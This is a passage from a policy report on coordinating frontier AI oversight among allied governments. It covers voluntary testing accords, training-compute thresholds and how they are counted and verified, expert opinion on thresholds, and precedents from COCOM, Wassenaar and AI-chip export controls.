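A company can leave a voluntary agreement whenever it likes, and a government can lose interest in one, but the accord is just as easy to abandon. President Biden's order on reporting large training runs lasted less than 15 months before his successor revoked it.

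Supporters can reply that the testing agreements survived that change of government. The administration renegotiated the earlier partnerships and then added three companies. Binding laws can weaken too, as New York's did before it took effect. The government also has influence as a customer, because agencies could make a test a condition of purchase. Under an agreement mentioned on NIST's news page, the institute will support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

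The record so far shows that companies will keep testing when the burden is small. They have the strongest reason to stop when a bad result would delay their most valuable model, which is also when the public most needs the test. A government that relied only on companies' goodwill would then have no clear legal means of requiring the test. It could solve this problem by passing its own law, while keeping full national control.

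### Companies that help to write the tests

Under the accord, the companies will meet to establish standards and best practices for their own systems. NIST also takes advice from a consortium of about 280 organisations, whose records it has not published, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that one of the consortium's groups will write early drafts of testing standards, which then go to standards bodies led by the private sector. A company could help write a standard, hire an auditor to check its compliance, and then advertise the result.

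Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It publishes guidance on safety and testing but does not license or certify models. Reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have formed a new standards body are unconfirmed, and CNA's account of the December meeting does not mention one. Even if the reports are right, governments would have no duty to accept the body's standards, and smaller developers would have reason to fear rules written by their largest competitors.

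The best reply is that companies have much of the expertise and their involvement does not always produce an easy test. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with the American institute. Government officials chose the subject because chemistry can serve both useful and harmful purposes. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, and the results were unflattering for the industry, since the models answered most questions even when they recognised a possible danger. But Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so one signatory of the accord has a large stake in a company that writes government tests. Officials could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing who wrote each test and having people without such ties review it.

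### Findings that other governments cannot check

Other countries will use American models whatever Washington decides, and they can't see much of the evidence behind its decisions. CAISSI leads only the unclassified evaluations, while the NSA runs the classified cyber test and decides which models are covered. If the NSA found a model below its threshold, a Japanese official might know neither the threshold nor the test. The official would also struggle to find the right person to ask. In October Trump put dealings with AI companies under a new Super Intelligence Force. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* names its four leaders, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISSI.

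Supporters reply that some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because the details of a test could help an attacker. They can also say that a sceptical government is free to test the model itself. Britain can get early access to do so, but most countries can't. They must rely on American findings or wait until the model is on sale and test the public version, with its safeguards on.

Washington could give allied governments more information without accepting anyone else's rules. NIST already publishes assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It could also publish a short summary of its methods and results for each American model it tests, once the model is on sale.

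## Whether training compute can serve as a common trigger

Each of the three positions needs a way to decide which models to examine closely. An international certifying body has to know which models its standard covers. Two institutes gain little from accepting each other's results unless they want the same models tested, and even a government that keeps full control must tell developers when to contact it. Training compute is the obvious candidate because the EU, South Korea and several American states already use it. But it works as a common trigger only if officials in different countries get roughly the same number for the same model, and if that number still has some connection with danger a few years later.

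### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler base much of their case on scaling laws, the regular relationship observed between a model's training compute and its loss (the size of the errors in its predictions). More compute brings lower loss, and models with lower loss can usually do more. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will therefore normally end up with a weaker model. A company could avoid a revenue threshold, however, by moving a model into a small subsidiary without making the model any worse, which is presumably why California's law counts affiliates' revenue.

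*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI that uses data up to May 2024, also recommends compute as a first filter, but cautions that particular abilities can appear quite suddenly even though loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from marking each answer only as right or wrong. The article responds that this distinction is often what matters, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't. Either way, a legislator can't use a scaling law to find how many FLOP it takes to train a model that can help with a cyberattack.

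The best-known case against compute is Hooker's 2024 paper *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy*. According to Heim and Koessler, she doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Critics also point out that nobody has given an evidence-based reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler accept some of these problems but think Hooker expects too much of a threshold, which only has to identify the models that someone should examine. That is a fair reply to the objection about risk, since a crude filter can still save work, but a weaker reply to the one about obsolescence, since a filter that misses dangerous models does not serve its purpose.

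Two developments have weakened the assumptions behind this debate. One assumption was that fine-tuning would use little compute compared with pre-training. Heim and Koessler knew of only one case, a small robotics model, in which it had used more than about 14 per cent as much. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. They have also built models that reason at length before answering. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 100 times as much compute on a question as one that writes 1,000, even if both took the same compute to train. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold regimes imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. It still recommends training compute as a preliminary screen, but not for governing what happens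 after training.

### Different totals for one model

Suppose the allies agreed on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but kept their own ways of counting. A developer trains a new model, spending compute on four things, and officials apply three counting rules: the narrow one that Heim and Koessler recommend, California's, and the European Commission's.

| What the developer spent (FLOP) | Pre-training only | California | EU |
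|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 7.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, 1.5 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Failed experiments, 1 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **7.5 × 10^25** | **9 × 10^25** | **1.05 × 10^26** |

Only the European count puts the model above the threshold. The highest total is 1.4 times the lowest, a difference Heim and Koessler would consider unimportant. They argue that the exact method is not critical while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a factor of 1.4 equals only about three months of growth. This is reasonable for following the industry's progress but less so for a law, because the developer either has the duty or doesn't.

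The European Commission has published the most detailed counting rules, and they leave plenty of room for disagreement.

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. The developer in the table could therefore lower its European total to 9 × 10^25 by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

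A developer that distils a smaller model from a larger "parent" model need not count the compute that trained the parent. If the parent took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller model took 5 × 10^24, the smaller model starts far below every threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the general point that distillation separates a model's abilities from the training run that first produced them.

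A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. The Commission's rule counts the training compute of both, so merging two models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, even if it was no better than either. California's definition refers to changes made to a preceding model and doesn't settle what happens when a model has two predecessors.

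Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and an Nvidia H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, so a government that gave less weight to low-precision operations would get a lower total than the Commission from the same records. Heim and Koessler would also count integer operations, in case developers stop relying on floating-point arithmetic.

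Compute spent on a failed experiment doesn't count toward the threshold. But if a run crashes and the developer restarts it from the last saved weights, the compute used to produce those weights must count because it shaped the final model. Officials would need the developer's logs to tell the two cases apart.

In reinforcement learning, a second model often scores the answers of the model being trained. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train such auxiliary models, but says less about the compute used to run them. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware method and includes the 32 chips that did the scoring during each reinforcement-learning stage, but another developer might leave them out in good faith.

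Developers who follow the same rules can still fall on different sides of a threshold, because the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that declares 9 × 10^25 floating-point operations may have used as many as 1.17 × 10^26. The Commission's guidelines are also not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act. A court could therefore change what counts, and an ally that had copied the Commission's method would then have to decide whether to follow.

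A common count is still possible. The allies could adopt one annex, much as New York adopted California's definition, and ask developers to report each component separately. Each government could then add up the parts that its own law covers.

### How a fixed number loses its meaning

Better algorithms and better data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need much less in two years:

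10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

A developer could then match today's model while staying well below the thresholds in South Korea and California, and only just above the EU's. The threefold annual fall is a round figure. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. That research predates most reasoning models, and progress may have sped up since, so the table also includes a tenfold annual fall as a deliberately high assumption.

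| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 times (assumed) | 10^24 | 10^22 |

Compounded over four years, the highest and lowest rates give results that differ by a factor of about 250. A legislature could probably wait a couple of years between reviews at the lowest rate, but at the highest, a 10^26 threshold would become nearly useless for catching models with today's abilities before most parliaments could amend it.

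Work done after pre-training adds further uncertainty. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that better fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If such a gain came on top of two years of threefold progress, today's 10^26 model would need only:

10^26 ÷ (9 × 5) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24, or 10^26 ÷ (9 × 20) ≈ 5.6 × 10^23

These are probably extreme values, because the yearly rate may already include some of the improvements after pre-training. Still, published estimates leave a government unsure by at least a factor of ten about what a model just under its threshold will be able to do in 2028.

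Governments could lower the threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Tests may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, and society may get better at defending itself, for example by repairing the software that attackers exploit. As training becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers firms with less money. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A government that wants to catch every model with a given dangerous ability has to lower it as algorithms improve, while one that wants to examine only the most advanced models of the day has to raise it.

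Treaty proposals that use the same unit can still set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which name a figure. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them would also regulate smaller runs, starting at 10^22 FLOP in one case and 10^25 in the other two.

### How many models cross the threshold

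Training runs have grown while the legal thresholds have stayed the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly known models with estimated training compute of 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it thinks fall below that level but can't rule out. The list stops in mid-2025. Only two models on it have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative.

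Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count below is cumulative and includes only notable models with their own training run, so a later version made by further training an existing model doesn't add to it.

| Date | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
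| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The middle scenario assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, or about tenfold every 18 months. The scenario also implies about 20 new models above 10^26 during 2026, more than three times the six a year in the earlier example of shared testing. The lower European threshold of 10^25 covers far more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

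The largest runs may grow more slowly than this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. If growth at the top slowed, the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP would still rise as smaller developers caught up. But the leading developers would have more reason to improve their models in ways that a training compute threshold barely captures.

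France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise its threshold and ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*), and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, although observers expected tens more models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission moved faster on the figure that helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, which it raised from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP after a public consultation while drafting its 2025 guidelines (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

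A common threshold is an improvement only if it is set at a good level. If the EU alone raised its threshold to 10^26, its figure would match those of the American states and South Korea, but the firm with the 4 × 10^25 model in the earlier comparison would then have no binding duty to evaluate it in any allied country.

### Checking a declared figure

A common trigger also works only if developers report their compute honestly or someone can catch those who don't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Some developers may not know their exact figures.

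Suppose a Canadian official doubts an American developer's declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP. On the Commission's values for an H100 chip, the calculation is:

9 × 10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 51 million chip-hours

That is 25,000 chips for about 84 days. The official asks the company that rented out the chips for its records, which show the same 25,000 chips busy for 120 days. If all that time went into training, the true figure would be nearly 1.3 × 10^26. The developer says the extra 36 days went on safety tests and failed experiments. This is plausible, and the developer could legally leave that work out of its figure. The rental records give the official a rough upper limit but don't show what the chips were doing. Even that limit would be too low if the developer had used 8-bit numbers, because the chips could then have done twice as much work.

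The official could also estimate compute from the model's test scores. Epoch tried this with models whose true compute it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on test scores would have wrongly placed that model above the European threshold. Epoch didn't use the method on reasoning models, because extra computation during use may change the relationship between training compute and scores.

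Information about a developer's total supply of chips would help officials detect the largest discrepancies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes public estimates of five leading developers' computing capacity and how they use it. An official could notice if a declared run was far larger than the company's chips allowed, or if most of the company's training capacity was unaccounted for. But these are outside estimates, too coarse to distinguish a run of 9 × 10^25 operations from one of 1.1 × 10^26.

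A real check requires access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how one country could check another's data centres:

1. Inspectors count the chips and use cameras or similar monitoring to make sure that none leaves.
2. The data centre keeps a register of every job the chips run.
3. Inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs to see whether they are what the register claims. They might start from saved weights, repeat a short stretch of training on the listed data, and compare the result with the next set of saved weights.
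4. The data centre shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a secret run above the threshold.

The first step could begin at once if governments allowed it. Sample reruns are harder, because they need a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's code and data. A developer might also spread a large run across many sites, each too small to attract an inspection. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly classifies rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but probably verifiable within about five years, given serious effort and purpose-built hardware.

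Both reports assume that a hostile state may be trying to cheat, which is a much harder problem than allies face. A Canadian official doesn't need cameras in a Virginia data centre if an American regulator has the legal power to read the developer's logs and will share what it finds. The Commission can request information from a developer, but the American institute lacks such legal power and tests under voluntary agreements. For now, a common threshold among allies would therefore be only as reliable as the developers' own declarations.

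### Other possible triggers

Governments could use something other than compute, or add something to it.

| Trigger | When a government can know it | Evidence for a foreign official | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Chip records and logs | Misses small but capable models |
| Capability results | Once there is a model to test | A repeat of the test, given access | Testers may not find the ability |
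| Revenue or spending | Before training | Company accounts | Says little about the particular model |
| Number of users | After release | Company figures | Misses dangerous models that few people use |
| Moving compute threshold | Once the largest current run is known | Records for two models | Drops older models that are still dangerous |

Capability results are closest to what governments worry about. But if the trigger is meant to decide which models to test, using capability results would require testing every model first. A short screening test could reduce the work, though developers might train their models to do badly on it. It would also work as a common trigger only if different institutes got similar results.

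Revenue and spending are easy to audit, and thresholds based on them protect small firms from rules meant for large ones. But they can also exempt a firm with $40 million in revenue that has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. A spending threshold, if set low enough, would cover such a firm sooner than a revenue threshold would. The allies would also have to agree on exchange rates and on which subsidiaries count.

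Governments could keep their workload steady with a moving threshold that covers any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In Epoch's middle scenario, developers release about 11 notable models above that level in 2030, whereas a total of more than 200 have passed a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP by then. But if the largest run grows from 4.6 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, the moving threshold rises from 4.6 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no longer covered even though it is as capable as one that was covered a year earlier. Developers would also have to know how much compute their competitors used, which most companies keep secret.

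Another version, "effective compute", adjusts for better algorithms. If algorithms are three times as efficient as in an agreed base year, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler regard this measure as a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Officials who assumed algorithms were 2.5 times as efficient would put the same run at 10^26, while those who assumed ten times would put it at 4 × 10^26. Officials would then argue about the efficiency estimate instead of the threshold.

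Combining compute with other criteria looks more promising, but the effect depends on whether a developer or model must meet all the criteria or only one. California's stricter duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold, so a developer below either one avoids them. The EU covers a model if it exceeds the compute threshold or if the Commission designates it on other grounds, so officials can still regulate a small distilled model once they know it is dangerous.

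A common trigger works better if either compute or capability is enough to set it off. A developer would notify its partner governments when a model passed an agreed amount of compute or when any institute found an alarming ability in it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly supports using compute to identify which models should get attention, and capability and risk thresholds to help decide whether a developer may go ahead and with what safeguards.

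### What experts told Oxford and the OECD

The best evidence of expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
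|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Developers above a compute threshold should assess risks further | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
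| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts clearly wanted harmonised thresholds but only weakly supported basing them on compute. On average they opposed a single figure, which is what most talk of a common threshold implies. They only slightly favoured two or more tiers (0.24), and many answered "I don't know" to both questions. They also agreed that the limits of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to apply (1.21), so their preference for those thresholds doesn't mean they thought them ready for use.

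Participants disagreed more about the statement that some thresholds should use training compute than about any other. Their views differed partly by employer. On using compute to select systems for further scrutiny, participants from companies averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies may know better how easily a developer can get round a compute threshold, but they would also bear the cost of the scrutiny.

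The survey is a weak guide to opinion in late 2026. It predates most reasoning models, only 116 people finished it, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Much of the disagreement is about facts that governments could collect. The cheapest experiment would be for a developer to give its complete training records for one model to regulators in, say, Brussels, Seoul, Sacramento and London, who would each calculate the total training compute without seeing the others' answers. If their totals differed by less than the 30 per cent that the Commission already tolerates, a common threshold would be workable. If they differed by a factor of two, the allies would need to agree on how to count compute before they argued about where to set the threshold.

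A second study would test whether the threshold catches the models with dangerous abilities. The institutes have evaluated dozens of models since 2024. They could list each model's training compute beside its results on cyberattacks, biology and other dangerous subjects, and count how many alarming results came from models below 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Because the institutes mostly choose large models, they would have to add a sample of small ones, especially distilled models and those that reason at length. Repeating the study every year would also show how fast the compute needed for each dangerous ability was falling, which matters more to a regulator than the average rate for all abilities.

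The allies should decide in advance what results would lead them to change a common compute threshold. They might agree, for example, to keep it as long as it caught at least nine in ten models with alarming evaluation results, and to lower it or switch to a capability screen if it caught fewer. A threshold that missed half of these models would give the public little protection, however many governments had adopted it.

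## How allies set and revised computing thresholds in export controls

Allied governments have agreed on a computing threshold before. The United States and Japan began coordinating their exports of the most powerful computers in 1984, and adopted a common performance threshold for them in 1991. They and a wider group of countries later raised the threshold many times, and in 2005 they replaced the formula used to measure performance. This is the closest precedent for a common compute threshold, although export controls restrict what outsiders can buy, while a safety threshold binds domestic developers.

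### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed by consensus on a list of goods, and each government then wrote the list into its own law and licensed its own exporters. For the most sensitive goods, a government also needed every other member's consent before it could approve a sale. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, counts this veto among COCOM's main features.

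After the Cold War, COCOM's members could no longer agree on which countries to control, and COCOM ended. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and has 42 members, according to the WTO. Russia is one of them. The members still agree on a common control list by consensus, but under the Arrangement's founding text each sale is the sole responsibility of the exporting state, so no member has a say over another's licences. Members report some of their refusals to the group, but McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that a member can still sell what another has just refused to sell.

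### Toshiba and Kongsberg

COCOM's veto did not help when a government misunderstood what its own company was selling. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. COCOM's rules prohibited the sale, but Toshiba Machine obtained a Japanese export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model.

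An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to COCOM in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. The case became public only in 1987. Japan then increased its penalties for illegal exports, and the US Congress restricted both companies' access to the American market. Experts disagreed about how much damage the deal had done, because Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter.

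The allies agreed on the rule in this case, but it failed because officials relied on the exporter's own description and were slow to doubt a domestic company. A training compute threshold has the same weakness as long as governments rely on developers' declarations.

Controls on computers worked better during the Cold War than afterwards. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a powerful Western computer. These machines were large and rare, and needed the manufacturer's help to run. Enforcement became harder as computers became smaller and more common. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in the 1990s Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers without the necessary licence. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog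 of more than 700 checks on exported computers in China, where the government decided when they could visit.

### From 195 to 190,000

The 1984 arrangement listed about ten computers by name. A new model joined the list if it could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations a second. The two governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to regard the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

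In June 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the definition of a supercomputer given in a White House statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its design by combining the peak speeds of its processors, giving less weight to operations on shorter numbers. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

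In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan accepted only 1,500. Two years later the Americans sought another increase, and Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995) argued that by agreeing, Japan would undermine its own security to help Clinton win California.

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Its closest allies could buy any computer without a licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. The disputed cases were in Tier 3, which included China, India, Israel and Russia. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers could buy computers of up to 2,000. The first two figures in the table are the definition shared by the United States and Japan. The rest are the American limits for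 civilian buyers in Tier 3, which also applied to military buyers from August 2000.

| Announced or agreed | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
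| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The seven increases match the count in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Over the whole period the threshold rose 974-fold:

log2(190,000 ÷ 195) ≈ 9.9 doublings

127 months ÷ 9.9 ≈ 13 months per doubling

The increases were uneven, however. The limit for civilian buyers stayed at 7,000 MTOPS from October 1995 to July 1999, then rose 27-fold in two and a half years. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so the 1996 rules would have required a licence to export many of these machines to a Chinese company.

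The allies did not act together either. In 1998, 31 of Wassenaar's 33 members supported freeing all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, but the United States and Britain objected, which blocked a consensus. In January 2002 the United States raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for the others, whose threshold remained at 28,000. Without a licence, American companies could then sell computers nearly seven times as powerful as those their foreign competitors could sell. State Department officials told GAO that the move might make it harder to reach consensus on other controls. By 2005 the common list had caught up with the American figure.

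### How officials chose the figure

Goodman and colleagues proposed a method for choosing a threshold that would also suit AI. They set two limits:

- The **lower limit** is the performance below which controls can't work, because the computers are too small, too numerous or too widely sold. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.
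- The **upper limit** is the performance at which the least demanding of the important military uses becomes possible. They found one group of uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000.

A sensible threshold lies between the two. Such a threshold was still possible in 1995, but they forecast that the lower limit would pass 7,000 within about two years. Any threshold would then be either too low to enforce or too high to prevent the first group of uses. They therefore recommended a review at least once a year. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

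The government used the 1995 study to justify its new limits, but paid much more attention to what it could control than to what was dangerous. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified the performance levels at which particular countries could put computers to military use. When President Clinton raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, his report to Congress covered 22 military uses, although an earlier study for the government had listed 172 that ran on computers up to that level.

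The increase to 190,000 had an even weaker basis. The administration told Congress that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Defense officials said they had based the figure on the market and on what they thought they could control. They had relied on information from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

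GAO's evidence shows that the government acted too early, though it may have been right about the trend, since some of the other companies planned to sell such servers from 2003. The evidence also gives reason to expect that officials with good information about an industry's products but little about the danger will tend to revise the threshold to suit the products.

### Clusters and a new formula

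The MTOPS threshold applied to single machines, so engineers could get around it by dividing a calculation among many linked computers, none of which needed a licence. India was already building parallel machines this way in the 1980s. It had bought an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but the safeguards kept other scientists from using it. By 1992 Indian engineers had combined 64 commercial processors into the Param 8600, which could perform 1.5 billion floating-point operations a second, or very roughly 1,500 MTOPS. The export threshold at the time was 195 MTOPS.

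By 2000, computer clusters built from widely available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), two and a half times the new export limit of 28,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). A government laboratory warned that ignoring such clusters led to "a false sense of security".

A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a single large computer. Experts at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the work by hand. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made powerful computers impossible to control, while a Defense Department analysis found that they could not match a single large machine. Both claims can be true, since a cluster might handle some military calculations well and others badly. MTOPS did not distinguish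 these cases because it left out factors such as how quickly processors exchanged data. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry experts found that computers' real performance differed from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

Experts had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, but the Wassenaar members did not agree on a new formula until December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American law the following April. Adjusted Peak Performance counts only 64-bit or longer floating-point operations, in trillions a second, and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once:

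APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, with a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for ordinary ones. A computer with vector processors therefore reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations a second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and one with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The Bureau gave vector processors a higher weight because vector machines did better on some important military calculations, but the weights were only a rough approximation.

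The new formula did not stop anyone from building a cluster. The Bureau cited Chinese clusters among the world's fastest computers as a reason to lift controls on less powerful machines. It focused on specialised computers that it could still control, which was probably its best remaining option.

After the members agreed on a new threshold, national law could take more than a year to catch up. They raised the threshold again in December 2009, but the president did not send Congress the report that American law requires until February 2011, 14 months later, according to the rule reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. If computers had kept improving at the pace of the earlier MTOPS increases, their performance would have about doubled in that time.

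### Thresholds for AI chips

In October 2022 the United States introduced a threshold for AI chips. Officials multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers it works with, in bits. Exports to China needed a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 was just above the threshold:

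312 × 16 = 4,992

This score largely solves the problem of comparing operations at different precisions, which the European Commission's count of training compute leaves unresolved. It counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, so a chip that performs twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score for both.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the rule's condition on data exchange and added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by selling several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the revised rule's lower thresholds.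 In April 2025 the US government required a licence for that chip too.

The United States then loosened its policy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider case by case sales to China of chips scoring below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. As in 2002, the United States made this change without negotiating it with its allies.

Japan and the Netherlands aligned their controls with the American ones in 2023 but did not adopt the chip score. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its controls in July, and in September the Dutch government began to require licences for some advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Each country controlled what its own companies made. This worked without a common number because American companies design most of the advanced chips, and the United States also claims authority over many chips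 made abroad with American technology. A safety threshold would be harder to divide up this way, since several allies have companies that train large models.

The allies could not easily work through Wassenaar, where Russia can block any change. Several of them instead introduced closely matching national controls, for example on quantum computers with at least 34 qubits (the basic units of quantum information) and low enough error rates. In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception for countries that had done this. It works in three steps:

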